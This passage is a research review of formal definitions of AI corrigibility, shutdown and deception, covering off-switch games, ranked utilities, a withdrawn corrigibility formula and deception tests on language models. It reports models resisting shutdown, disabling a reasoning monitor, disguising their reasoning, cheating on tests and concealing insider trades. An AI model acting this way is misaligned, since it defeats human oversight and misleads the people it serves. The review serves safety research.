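In the 2015 conditions an agent must not "attempt" to manipulate anyone, and the formal requirements concern its incentives. To check either, you need to know what the agent is aiming at. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, proposed a definition that looks only at behaviour and its consequences. Their example is a chatbot trained to keep people talking. It first shapes the conversation, then the user decides whether to end it, and then the chatbot either stops or finds a way to carry on. An agent is "shutdown instructable" if it meets three conditions:

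- Obedience: whenever the human requests a shutdown, the agent shuts down, along with any agents it has created.
- Vigilance: the agent ensures that the human requests a shutdown whenever, given what the human knows, continuing has a lower expected value than stopping.
- Caution: shutting the agent down does not leave the human below a neutral level of utility, which Carey and Everitt set at zero.

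Without the third condition, an agent could satisfy the other conditions and still avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable, so that even a vigilant human would have good reason to keep it running.

Carey and Everitt proved that, with any shutdown-instructable agent, the human can expect to do no worse than the neutral level. When continuing looks worse than stopping, the human asks the agent to stop and it does. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good as stopping. Either way, the human does at least as well as if the agent always shut down, and by the third condition, always shutting down is no worse than neutral.

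Testers can check this definition without seeing inside the agent or assuming that it maximises anything. But it allows some manipulation that the 2015 conditions forbid. For example, an agent that cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power could satisfy the definition, because a vigilant human would still want it to continue. The definition applies to an agent and a human together, so a chatbot could satisfy it with an attentive user but fail it with a distracted one, much as the privacy of a voting system depends on what its voters check.

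A weaker condition, shutdown alignment, requires only that the agent stop whenever continuing would be worse. Carey and Everitt describe a chatbot that tricks the user into asking for the opposite of what they want and then does the opposite of what they ask. The chatbot meets the weaker condition and the user gets the right outcome, but the user has no control over the chatbot. If the user came to care only about being obeyed, it would always fail them. Carey and Everitt prove that obedience and vigilance together are equivalent to a form of control that holds under such changes of mind, provided they don't make the human less vigilant.

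Carey and Everitt also used the definition to compare earlier methods. CIRL, utility indifference and a later version of utility indifference each satisfy the definition, or a weak form of it, only under strong assumptions. Carey and Everitt's own method imposes the three conditions as constraints on the agent. But vigilance and caution both refer to the human's true utility function, and they concede that anyone who had that function could instead build an agent to maximise it.

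### When the robot knows something the human doesn't

In the original off-switch game, the human knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) showed that without this assumption, the two may do best if the robot sometimes bypasses the human, even when the human is perfectly rational and they share the same goal.

In their example a person wants to delete some files. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the AI knows whether its code is of a legacy or a modern type. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

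| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always waits for permission, the person learns nothing about the code. Running it is worth −1 on average on version 1.0, so the person refuses, and +2 on version 2.0, so the person agrees. The expected value is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. A better plan is for the AI to run legacy code without asking and wait only when the code is modern. The person then knows that the code is modern whenever the AI waits, and allows it to run only on version 2.0. The expected value of this plan is (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4.

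Garber and colleagues proved that an AI can always defer without loss if the human knows everything it knows, and never needs to defer if it knows everything the human knows. Between these extremes, giving the human more information can make the AI defer less. In one example with three versions, 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, if the human sees only the first digit, the best plan is for the AI always to defer, and the expected value is 1. If the human sees the whole number, the best plan is for the AI to run one type of code without asking, and the expected value rises to 4/3.

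Letting the AI and the person communicate helps if the AI can say everything it knows. In the first example, an AI that tells the person which code it has can always wait, and the person will run the code only in the +3 and +5 cases, for an expected value of 2. But Garber and colleagues found games in which allowing the AI one extra message changes its behavior from always waiting to hardly ever waiting.

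In these examples, bypassing the human serves the human's interests as the model defines them. The result therefore shows that maximising the human's payoff and preserving the human's control are different goals, but it doesn't show that such an AI is dangerous. Garber and colleagues think the difference matters because a payoff function may not capture everything people want. They kept the other assumptions of the original game, including free feedback and a single round, and left open how often such cases arise in practice.

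### Ranked goals

If maximising a single payoff doesn't guarantee deference, a designer can give deference priority over everything else. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that AI systems need this kind of ranking, known as lexicographic utility, in addition to uncertainty and a way of representing people's incomplete preferences. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, built a ranking from five utility functions:

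1. waiting for the human's approval
2. keeping the off switch working
3. saying only true things
4. avoiding irreversible effects
5. doing the task

Nayebi adds these up with weights far enough apart that the lower goals can't outweigh the higher ones. Suppose the weights are 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1, and the task scores between −1 and 1. On the first goal, waiting scores +1 and acting without approval scores −1, so skipping approval lowers the total by 2 × 7 = 14. Waiting doesn't interfere with the switch, so the second goal gives no reason to skip approval. The other goals could add at most 8 from truthfulness, 3 from reversibility and 2 from the task, or 13 altogether.

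For a single round of Garber and colleagues' game, Nayebi proved that every optimal policy waits, leaves the switch working, tells the truth, avoids irreversible effects and only then pursues the task. This holds whatever each side knows and however badly the human decides. Nayebi also proved that corrigibility and benefit to the human are logically independent, so corrigibility doesn't guarantee a good outcome, but the human can expect to benefit if Carey and Everitt's conditions of vigilance and caution also hold.

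The agent defers because its highest-ranked goal is to defer. Most of the difficulty is therefore in defining and measuring the five goals. The truthfulness score, for instance, requires only that every sentence be true, so an assistant that misleads people with carefully chosen facts receives the maximum score. Nayebi regards learning to measure the goals accurately as an ordinary machine-learning problem. But an agent with a badly learned measure of deference has a fault similar to that of Carey's robot.

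Nayebi's second main theorem covers many rounds, agents that create other agents, and goals learned with some error. It gives an upper bound on the probability that the agent ever acts without approval, lies or does something irreversible. The theorem assumes that any agent it creates inherits the same five goals, and that the margins between the goals are larger than 2Bγ/(1 − γ). Here B is the sum of the weights (with the last multiplied by the largest possible task value), and γ is how much the agent values a reward one round later compared with the same reward now. The smallest margin can't exceed the fourth weight, and B is more than four times that weight, so the assumption can hold only if γ is below 1/9. An agent that cares so little about the future has little reason to resist shutdown anyway. The bound also grows at least ninefold with each extra round, so it soon stops ruling anything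 out unless the errors are extremely small.

Attackers might also alter an agent after its release. Nayebi proved that no program can decide, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever break the rules, though checking a limited number of steps is feasible. Nayebi uses separate goals partly because, as he also proved, no single reward function can make an agent corrigible in every environment of a certain kind. Others have still looked for a single formula for corrigibility. Max Harms proposed one but later withdrew it.

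### How hard is the shutdown problem?

In *The shutdown problem* (2024), the philosopher Elliott Thornley reduced the 2015 requirements to three: agents should shut down when someone presses a shutdown button, not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. Thornley calls designing such agents an engineering problem but thinks decision theorists can help with it.

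Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, questions whether researchers have shown that the problem is hard in the cases that matter most. Thorstad focuses on agents whose actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, and drops the requirement that the agent not cause its own shutdown. If an agent is about to do something catastrophic, it may be good for it to encourage people to switch it off. So even the short list of requirements is open to dispute.

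Thornley proved that, under six assumptions, an agent will reliably prevent the shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen when the button stays unpressed. Five of the assumptions are fairly standard principles of consistent choice. The sixth is that the agent cares only about results, and not about whether it has tampered with the button. Thorstad replies with the example of a dog that finds something disgusting on a walk and would rather eat it, but drops it when asked. Similarly, an agent might comply with a shutdown request because it takes the request as evidence that carrying on risks disaster, or because it respects people's wishes.

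The first part of this reply is the reasoning behind the off-switch game, so it has the same weakness, since Carey's faulty robot receives the request and has no reason to change its mind. The second part assumes that the agent already respects people's wishes, which is much of what designers are trying to achieve. Thorstad is right, though, that Thornley's theorem doesn't show how likely agents are to ignore an urgent warning of catastrophe. Estimating that likelihood requires further assumptions about what the agents will believe and value.

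Thorstad makes a similar objection to a 2023 result by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar. They assumed that a trained agent is equally likely to have any reward function that would have produced the right behaviour in training. Most of these functions may favour avoiding shutdown in a new situation. Thorstad answers that training carries over to new situations. For example, a model that has learned not to steal garden snakes probably won't steal an albino one.

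Thorstad also thinks the experimental evidence is limited. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4, got around the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When the prompt told them to comply, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Thorstad notes that this was a single task with no serious harm at stake, and that researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three models by explaining how to comply.

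Thorstad's other main objection is that some solutions make agents perform worse. Thornley proposed training agents to have no preference between futures of different lengths, so that they gain nothing by delaying shutdown. Carissa Cullen, Thornley and others (2026) trained agents this way in small grid worlds, where they collect coins and can press a button that delays shutdown. The agents learned to choose more or less at random between a short run and a long one, and to collect as many coins as they could in either. If a short run yields 1 coin and a long one 100, such an agent averages 50.5, about half what it could have collected. Thorstad points out that adding coins to the long run can make the loss as large as you like.

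Some of this loss is unavoidable, because the method is meant to stop agents from delaying their own shutdown to earn more coins. Cullen and colleagues accept the loss for that reason. Thorstad thinks developers should establish how likely agents are to resist shutdown, and why, before deciding to accept it.

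## A formula for corrigibility withdrawn by its author

Nayebi's ranking puts deference first but keeps other goals below it. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, had earlier proposed making corrigibility an AI's only goal, in a June 2024 series of posts called Corrigibility as Singular Target (CAST). One of the posts gave a formula for measuring corrigibility. In November 2025 Harms withdrew the formula, reporting that an AI maximising it would have a reason to ruin the world.

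The overview of the series, *0. CAST* (Harms, 2024), describes corrigibility as the simple idea of keeping a particular person or group, called the principal, in charge. Obedience, caution, openness and willingness to be shut down all come from this idea, so Soares and colleagues' separate conditions from 2015 would follow from a single goal. Harms has two main reasons for making corrigibility the AI's only goal. He argues that almost any other goal gives an AI a reason to protect itself, which may override corrigibility. He also thinks corrigibility is much simpler than human values, so designers have a better chance of conveying it to a machine. He would still prefer that nobody build a superintelligent AI for now.

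### Measuring a person's power

To turn "in charge" into a number, Harms started from the idea that people have power when their actions express their values and the world responds to those actions. In his example, Queen Alice values pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50. She orders her favourite dish 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. If her servants always bring what she orders, her expected value is 0.9 × 80 + 0.05 × 10 − 0.05 × 50 = 70. If she ordered according to randomly chosen values instead, every dish would be equally likely and her expected value would be about 13. Her power is the difference, about 57. It falls to 31 if her servants bring the right dish only 70% of the time.

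If her servants ignore her orders and read her favourite from her body language, she gets pizza every night but has no power, because nothing she does makes any difference.

Harms's general formula averages over all the values a person might have. If we assume that an action fully reveals the values behind it and that the AI can bring about any outcome, it simplifies to

power = E[v(f(v′, v))] − E[v(f(v′, v′))]

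Here v and v′ are two sets of values picked independently at random, and f is the outcome the AI brings about. The first argument of f is the person's true values, which the AI may be able to detect, and the second is the values their action expresses. Both terms measure how good the outcome is according to v. The action expresses v in the first term and v′ in the second. The true values are v′ in both terms, so the AI gets no credit for reading Alice's face.

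The full measure compares a person's power under the AI's policy with their power if the AI did nothing. It then multiplies the result by how similar the person's values are in the two cases, to discourage brainwashing. Harms picked v and v′ from a fixed distribution that favours simple values. If he had used people's actual values, the AI could have raised its score by making those values more random.

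Harms told readers not to trust the mathematics. He wrote that the measure "almost certainly doesn't actually capture what I mean by 'corrigibility'", and that making such a formula central to an AI's training would be a grave mistake. He thought it safer to train on carefully chosen examples of corrigible behaviour. One fault he listed is that the similarity factor penalises an AI for discussing philosophy with someone who then changes their mind. A reader added that the factor would stop the AI from protecting people against manipulation by others, and Harms agreed.

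He even had doubts about the subtracted term, because he noticed that an AI could raise its score by taking an outcome that suits one set of values and making it worse for people with different values. He wrote that this needed more thought.

### Ruin scores higher than obedience

Suppose a person wants either a park or a library, and these two possible sets of values are equally likely. Getting the right one is worth 1 and getting the other is worth 0. An obedient AI builds whatever the person asks for. A ruinous AI first checks whether the request matches what the person wants. If it does, the AI floods the town, which is worth −10 to everyone. Otherwise, it builds what the person asked for.

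| v and v′ | Obedient AI | Ruinous AI |
|---|---|---|
| Same | 1 − 1 = 0 | −10 − (−10) = 0 |
| Different | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − (−10) = 11 |
| Average | 0.5 | 5.5 |

When v and v′ are the same, the two terms cancel, so the flood doesn't lower the AI's score. When they differ, the flood appears only in the subtracted term and raises the score. A worse flood would raise it further. If the flood were worth −1,000, the average would be 500.5.

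The formula rewards obedience only when a person's action doesn't match their values. The ruinous AI floods the town when the two do match, which is the case to expect in real use because people mostly ask for what they want.

The AI can exploit the subtracted term without knowing v if it can produce an outcome that nearly everyone would hate. Harms had thought the term was safe because the AI sees only v′ there, so it can't aim for an outcome that is bad by the standard of v in particular. As with utility indifference, the problem came from subtracting something that represents what people value.

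Harms published the formula on 9 June 2024 and the flaw on 19 November 2025, so the time to discovery is 17 months. He came across the flaw while working through a toy problem at another forum user's request. According to Harms, none of the researchers who read his work seemed to have noticed it, but few people had checked the mathematics, and as far as he knew no other MIRI researcher had examined it seriously. Readers had found other faults, so they weren't simply taking the formula on trust.

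Harms had also tested the formula on a version of the shutdown-button problem and concluded that it mostly produced the right behaviour. That kind of test shows that a good policy can score well, but not that every bad policy scores worse. Bernhard and colleagues, by contrast, used insecure voting schemes to test whether security definitions ruled out bad cases.

Harms considered two repairs:

- Drop the subtracted term. In the example, the obedient AI then scores 1 and the ruinous one −4.5. But when a person's request is unclear, the AI would do whatever suits the most common values. Since most goals are easier to reach with more power, it might gather power until the person clarified.
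- Pick a third set of values to serve as the true values in the subtracted term, so that the action there no longer always matches them. The obedient AI then scores 0.5 and the ruinous one 0.25. Harms objected that this version was more complicated, kept the minus sign and no longer clearly described power.

He discarded the formula, keeping it only as a cautionary tale. He added warnings to the original posts, and *0. CAST* now states that the formula "failed catastrophically".

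Harms still defends corrigibility as the best single goal for a powerful AI, and MIRI's page *Max Harms* lists CAST as his main research focus. The argument for the goal never depended on the formula, but without one there is no precise statement of what the AI should aim for. In *AI Corrigibility Debate*, a recorded conversation posted five days before he published the flaw, Harms said he didn't know how to define corrigibility mathematically and that it was an open question whether corrigibility is a single concept. He suggested testing this by asking many people what a perfectly corrigible agent would do in various situations and seeing whether they agree.

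### Can developers correct a near miss?

Harms also claimed in the 2024 series, without relying on the formula, that an AI that is almost corrigible should help its developers fix its remaining faults, since it wants them to be able to correct it. Harms compared this to a basin, where an AI that starts anywhere inside would gradually move towards full corrigibility at the bottom. If so, developers could begin with a rough approximation and improve it.

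Jeremy Gillen, a former MIRI researcher, disputed this in the debate. He and Harms both expect disaster if companies rush ahead, and both would choose corrigibility over trying to give an AI human values. Gillen prefers corrigibility because developers would have to get human values right on the first try, whereas a corrigible AI would let them correct mistakes. But he doesn't think that finding ways in which an agent is not corrigible and patching them one by one works as engineering.

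Harms conceded much of this in the same post that withdrew the formula, and credited Gillen with persuading him. The basin picture measures distance by how corrigible an AI is, but developers can change that only by changing the AI's internal workings, and a small improvement in corrigibility might require a very different machine. Perhaps neural networks can become nearly corrigible but never fully so. Developers with a nearly corrigible AI might then have to start again with a new design.

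Harms also came to expect that developers would soon run out of visible faults to fix. He compares this to repairing an engine that makes a grinding noise. When the noise stops, the mechanic can't be sure the fault has gone, but can find out by driving the car. Testing a very powerful AI this way could cause an irreversible catastrophe. Harms thinks developers might be able to work out what else to check if they had a good theory of how minds work, but they don't.

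In *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (December 2025), Gillen also argues that repeated testing will quickly remove every problem developers can detect, then stall before it reaches the main ones. One commenter who had been fairly optimistic about the basin replied that they now agreed there isn't much of one.

Another reader was more hopeful, telling Harms that ordinary training makes small changes, so developers may never need a large jump. The reader added that a corrigible AI could do valuable work well before it was capable enough for its remaining faults to matter. This is a reasonable defence of a more modest plan, but it doesn't address Gillen's main point, because developers would still need some way to tell whether the small changes were taking them in the right direction.

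### A transformation that can be applied to almost any goal

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) treats corrigibility as a modification of whatever goal an AI already has. Hudson had earlier written a response to Harms's series. The paper first came out in 2025 and appeared at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2026.

In Hudson's definition, people change an agent's goal by sending updates through designated channels, and a shutdown order counts as an update. The goal is corrigible if the best actions would stay the same no matter which situations updates stopped changing the goal in. A robot that goes out of its way to disable its shutdown signal fails this test, because it would have no reason to do so if the signal had no effect.

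The transformation works as follows:

1. Give the agent a free choice, with every action, between accepting and refusing updates.
2. Work out how well each action would serve the original goal if the agent refused all updates.
3. Reward the agent by that amount as soon as it picks the action, whether or not it actually refuses. The agent cares only about this immediate reward.
4. Add a small bonus, δ, for accepting updates.

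The agent's reward is Q(s, a₀) + δ if it accepts an update and Q(s, a₀) if it refuses. Here, Q(s, a₀) is the long-run value, under the original goal, of taking action a in situation s while refusing updates.

Hudson's example is a robot heading for a target. The direct route crosses a tile that sometimes triggers a shutdown request, and a button off to one side disables the tile. Suppose the target is worth 10, the detour to the button costs 1, the tile triggers a request half the time, and δ is 0.5:

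| Action | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Go direct, refuse updates | 10 | 10 |
| Press the button first, refuse updates | 9 | 9 |
| Press the button first, accept updates | 9 | 9.5 |
| Go direct, accept updates | 5 | 10.5 |

Under the original goal, the robot refuses shutdown, or presses the button if its designers forbid refusal. The transformed goal makes it go straight to the target and accept any shutdown request on the way. The method gives the robot its reward before anything happens, so the robot loses nothing if it is later shut down, whereas utility indifference compensates the robot for being shut down.

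Hudson proved that the transformed goal is corrigible and that, until someone requests an update, the agent performs as well on the original goal as it did before the transformation. The results assume, among other things, that the original goal does not itself concern what goals the agent has. The performance result also assumes that the world responds to what the agent does and not to which goal it has. Hudson expects that if this last assumption fails, the corrigible agent would usually benefit, because people would cooperate with it more readily.

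Blocking the update channel must also have some downside for the agent, because the transformation itself gives the agent no reason to avoid blocking it. If the agent gains from blocking the channel, it will do so. Carey's robot avoided its shutdown button when it could reuse the parts, and a robot with a transformed goal would take the parts too. Under Hudson's definition, that robot is still corrigible, because it would want the parts even if updates had no effect. Hudson acknowledges that an agent may prevent shutdown as a side effect of something else, and suggests combining the method with incentives for cautious behaviour.

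The basic transformation also doesn't solve Soares and colleagues' problem with the heavy machinery. An agent that gets one more point for writing software that ignores shutdown commands will still write it. Hudson's extended version penalises building agents that aren't corrigible, and he proves that corrigibility then passes from each agent to the next. But this version assumes a known list of the actions that create such agents, and Hudson leaves defining that list in general to future work.

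In practice nobody can calculate Q exactly, so a second part of the AI, called the critic, has to learn to predict it. Hudson tried this in two small grid worlds. In the first, the transformed goal usually produced the intended behaviour and the alternatives almost never did. In the second, the transformed goal came closest to the intended behaviour, though giving the agent a large reward for accepting updates did about as well.

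Hudson also gave three language models programming tasks that they could pass only by cheating on the tests. A monitor read their reasoning and would shut them down if it saw that they meant to cheat. When the models knew they could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time. When the prompt described the transformed goal instead, the rate fell to 1%, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from about 17% to 0.1%. They still cheated on 92% of the tasks, as intended, because the method leaves the original goal unchanged. The experiment shows that the models will follow a description of the transformed goal, but it doesn't test whether training would give them that goal, as the theorems assume.

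As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a criticism of the transformation. This is only weak evidence that the transformation is sound, because very few people are looking for flaws. Harms said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that effectively nobody works on corrigibility full-time.

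## Formal definitions of honesty and deception

Researchers were writing formal definitions of honest communication well before anyone tried to define corrigibility. In the 1990s, developers wanted software agents from different companies to exchange messages, for example to negotiate a purchase, so they needed to agree on what each kind of message meant. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, a standards body, adopted definitions under which an agent can properly assert only what it believes.

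### A standard that requires sincerity

The standard, FIPA (2002), defines 22 kinds of message. The basic one is "inform". An agent may inform another agent of a claim only if it meets three conditions:

1. It believes the claim.
2. It intends the receiver to believe the claim too.
3. It doesn't already think that the receiver knows whether the claim is true.

An agent that lies is therefore misusing the message type. According to a footnote, an agent might have good reason to be insincere, for instance to protect confidential information, but such cases are outside the standard's scope. An agent can keep a secret by sending a "refuse" message instead.

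Icard, Bourgne and colleagues (2026) point out in *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts* that every proper assertion is sincere by construction under this standard. But nobody outside an agent can check what it believes. Munindar Singh raised this objection in the late 1990s, while FIPA was still drafting. In *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, Singh argues that even someone who knows every detail of an agent's construction can't settle what it believes, because existing theories of belief don't give a unique answer. This problem matters most when the agents work for people with competing interests, as in online commerce.

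Singh proposed defining messages by the public commitments they create. Raising your hand at an auction counts as a bid whatever you had in mind. Similarly, an agent that informs another of a claim commits itself to the claim being true, to believing it, and to having reason to know it. If a seller's agent reports that a parcel has shipped, the buyer can find out whether it has. The buyer can't directly check whether the agent believes its report, though the agent might reveal that it doesn't by contradicting itself.

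This makes assertions easier to enforce, but it doesn't define honesty. An agent breaks the commitment to truth whether it lies about the parcel or makes an honest mistake. A buyer may only need to know that the commitment was broken, but someone deciding whether to trust the agent with something more important would want to know whether it lied.

### Belief and intention read off behaviour

Francis Rhys Ward and three co-authors kept belief and intention in their definition of deception, but tried to make both testable. Their 2023 paper, *Honesty Is the Best Policy*, describes a situation as a causal diagram in which some variables are agents' decisions and others are their payoffs. It then defines belief and intention by how an agent would behave if parts of the diagram changed. Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026), in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, restate the definitions:

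- An agent believes a claim if it acts as though it had observed that the claim is true, and would have acted differently had it observed that the claim is false.
- An agent intentionally causes an outcome if the outcome is its reason for choosing one policy (a rule for what to do in each situation) over another. The test is whether the other policy would be at least as good for the agent if the outcome were guaranteed anyway.

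An agent S deceives an agent T about a claim if:

1. S intentionally causes T's decision.
2. T believes the claim, and it is false.
3. S does not believe the claim.

Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) work through a war game between two players, S and T, in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*. S is strong with probability 90% and weak otherwise, and only S knows which. S defends or retreats, then T decides whether to attack. T wants to attack only if S is weak. S gets 2 points if T doesn't attack, and 1 point for defending when strong or retreating when weak.

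S does best by always defending. T then attacks only if S retreats, because a defender is probably strong. When S is weak, retreating would earn it 1 point and bring an attack, while defending earns 2. All three conditions for deception hold in this case:

1. If T were certain not to attack, a weak S would rather retreat and get 3 points. S therefore defends in order to prevent an attack, so it intentionally causes T's decision.
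2. T holds back, as it would if it had seen that S was strong, and would have attacked if it had seen that S was weak. T therefore believes that S is strong, which is false.
3. S does not believe that it is strong.

Ward and his co-authors proved several results suggesting that the definitions match the ordinary concepts. Under these definitions, an agent can't believe both a claim and its negation, or have a false belief about something it directly observes. It also can't intentionally cause an outcome it has no influence over, and if it intentionally causes an outcome, its action was a cause of that outcome. They also tested language models that they had instructed or trained to deceive.

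Sahbane and colleagues used the definition to train agents that don't deceive. One method cuts the link between S's action and T's decision during training, so S has no reason to try to influence T. This works in the war game but fails in a second game, where S knows a number that T has to guess. S usually benefits when T guesses right, but one time in ten S gains more if T picks a particular wrong number. Influencing T is S's only way to score, so with the link cut, S learns nothing. Another method, shielding, starts from a policy known to be safe and switches to a better one only after checking that the new policy doesn't deceive in any possible situation. Shielding found the best honest policy in both games, but it is practical only because the games are tiny and T's behaviour is fixed.

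The check also depends on which alternative policy S's behaviour is compared with. Sahbane and colleagues used the honest one, under which S defends if strong and retreats if weak. Suppose they had used "always retreat" instead. Even if T were certain not to attack, S would average 2.9 points by always defending and only 2.1 by always retreating, so it wouldn't switch. By that comparison S doesn't intend to prevent the attack, so its behaviour no longer counts as deception.

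### Hard cases

As with ballot secrecy, people can test a definition of deception on cases about which they already have firm opinions, such as misleading someone with true statements. Starace and colleagues note that any action can deceive under the 2023 definition, including a true statement. (In the war game, S makes no statements at all.) Some narrower definitions don't cover this case. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), for example, describes deception as an attempt to mislead with "untrue information". That excludes the behavior Dogra and colleagues found when they had language models write about legislation. According to Starace and colleagues, the models misled readers through strategic phrasing while remaining literally accurate.

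It is less clear when withholding information counts as deception. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) reports that philosophers disagree about whether letting someone keep a false belief is deception, and that some also count preventing a person from learning the truth. Under the 2023 definition, silence is deception if it meets the three conditions. Suppose a car dealer knows that an engine is cracked and says nothing. If the buyer assumes the engine is sound and pays full price, the dealer has deceived the buyer. If the buyer has no belief about the engine's condition and pays for an inspection, the dealer has concealed the crack but not deceived anyone, because the buyer has no false belief. This distinction seems reasonable, but it means an AI system could satisfy a rule against deception while keeping its users ignorant.

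The definition has more trouble with agents whose behaviour doesn't depend on the claim. Starace and colleagues note that if an agent would act the same whether a claim was true or false, its behaviour can't show whether it believes the claim. If T in the war game is a pacifist who never attacks, then under the definition T can't have a false belief about S's strength, so nothing S does can deceive T about it. Likewise, a chatbot that tells a user something false doesn't count as deceiving them if the falsehood makes no difference to any decision in the model.

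The same limitation applies to the deceiver. In the war game, a weak S defends, as it would if it were strong, so on a strict reading of the test it has no belief about its strength, even though it has observed it. The third condition still holds because it requires only that S not believe it is strong. If it had required S to believe that it is weak, the definition's standard example would not have counted as deception. But the wording also covers a deceiver who has no idea whether the claim is true, a case philosophers also disagree about.

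Beliefs also come in degrees, but the 2023 definition counts an agent as believing a claim if it acts as though certain of it. When S defends, T is only 90% sure that S is strong, but counts as believing it. Suppose T could also send a scout, which is worth 0.95 to T whatever S's strength. Holding back is worth 1 if S is strong and 0 if S is weak, which averages 0.9, so T sends the scout. T would not send the scout if it knew S's strength, so it counts as believing neither that S is strong nor that S is weak. Under the definition, a weak S that defends has therefore not deceived T, even though it has left T 90% sure that S is strong.

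Ward and a different group of co-authors faced a similar choice when they defined honesty in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward et al., 2026). They count an answer as honest if it is the one the agent considers most likely. They chose this over a definition based on reported probabilities because they think it is conceptually clearer and because language models mostly assert facts. They acknowledge that a question could instead be about how confident the agent is, which would require a different definition of honesty. But under this definition, an agent that gives sunshine a probability of 34%, and rain and fog 33% each, can answer "The sun is shining" and count as honest, though most listeners would feel misled if they knew these probabilities.

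### Dropping intention

Peter Park and colleagues avoided most of these questions by defining AI deception as the systematic inducement of false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, notes that this definition doesn't require the AI to have beliefs or goals. Park and colleagues could therefore group bluffing in games with sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) because the two create similar risks. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) also avoids attributing intention to a model. Under its definition, a signal is deceptive if it systematically induces false beliefs that change the receiver's actions in the sender's favour.

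Shkolnikov uses a thought experiment to show what such definitions leave out. A machine tosses two coins. One decides whether it will trade on insider information, and the other decides whether it will admit this to the user. A quarter of the time, it trades and doesn't admit it. Those runs look deceptive, but nothing in the machine chose the false report because of its effect on anyone. Weighting the coins makes the pattern more common without changing this. Suppose the weighted machine almost always trades and almost always denies it, and a manager who reads the reports lets the profits stand. The definitions then disagree:

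| Definition | Is the machine deceptive? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| *AI Deception* | Yes | Its reports regularly mislead the manager, to the trader's benefit |
| Ward and co-authors | No | It would behave the same if the manager were certain to leave the profits alone |
| Shkolnikov | No | It has no intent to mislead |

Starace and colleagues adapt the 2023 definition to algorithms and look for intention in the design. The machine would meet their version of the intention condition if somebody weighted the coins to protect the profits.

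The manager is worse off whichever definition is right, so a definition that leaves out intention makes sense for deciding who needs protection. Intention matters more for predicting what the system will do next. If the manager starts checking the trading records, the coins will fall as before, but an agent that wants to keep the profits may look for a better way to hide the trade.

Language model researchers have not settled on one definition of deception. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which has models play the social game Among Us, counts hiding information and speaking in ways that invite a false belief as deception. It measures deception by its effect on other players' beliefs and votes. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) make no assumption about what a model believes. They tested 38 models in a game where the player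 with a secret role gains by lying about it. Every model lied at least once, though some played as few as two rounds. Starace and colleagues reviewed 18 papers on deceptive algorithms in games and found that 39% gave no formal definition of deception.

### Measuring belief and intention in a language model

Wu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, kept intention and tried to measure it. They define deception by a language model as a deliberate attempt to conceal or fabricate facts in order to create or maintain a belief that the model itself considers false. They gave 16 models puzzles about who can contact whom through a chain of acquaintances, with nothing in the prompt to encourage lying. Each model got two scores:

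- The intention score compares accuracy on unbroken chains with accuracy on equally long chains that have a missing link. If a model is right 90% of the time on unbroken chains and 60% on broken ones, the basic score is log(0.9/0.6), or about 0.41. A model with no preference scores zero.
- The behaviour score is the probability that a model gets a long question wrong but then gets a related, easier question right. Wu and colleagues treat the easier answer as evidence of what the model really believes.

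They correct both scores for any general preference for the words "yes" or "no". They acknowledge that neither score is enough alone, because a consistent mistake can produce a high intention score and a lack of ability can produce a high behaviour score. But they regard high values of both as strong evidence of deception. For most models, both scores rose as the puzzles got harder.

Shkolnikov objects that ordinary limits on ability could explain the uneven errors, and that Wu and colleagues don't show that misleading the user benefits the model. The objection holds even when both scores are high, because carelessness alone can produce them. Suppose a model assumes that a long chain is complete unless it spots a gap. It will do well on unbroken chains and badly on broken ones, but it will spot the gap when the question is short.

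Shkolnikov also doubts that a later answer reveals an earlier belief. He told two open models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, to choose secretly from ten options and reply only "DONE". When the models were later asked what they had chosen, their answers were spread across the options. Every run had produced the same text up to that point, so there was no stored choice to report. When the prompt instead stated the secret choice, the models assigned it a probability of about 99.9%.

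In another experiment, a simulated trader that had used an insider tip was asked whether it had received any non-public information. Shkolnikov varied whether the manager already knew the answer. When the manager didn't know, the preference for concealing the tip was 33 percentage points higher for Gemma and 13 points higher for Qwen. This is close to the test that Ward and his co-authors' definition calls for, since it varies whether a lie could work and measures the change in behaviour. But the effect depended heavily on how Shkolnikov worded the question. With positive wording it was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen, and with negative wording it was 8 points and 1 point.

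The evidence about the models' goals was weaker. Telling the trader to maximise returns made concealment more likely even when concealing the tip would lose money. Telling it exactly how to mislead the manager raised concealment far more than giving it only a motive, by 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen. Shkolnikov concludes that none of these experiments shows that a deceptive goal belongs to the model itself rather than coming from the prompt or the training data. The 2023 definition doesn't require the goal to be the model's own. That seems right for safety purposes, since a goal that comes from a prompt or training data can do as much harm as any other.

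### Honest mistakes and true lies

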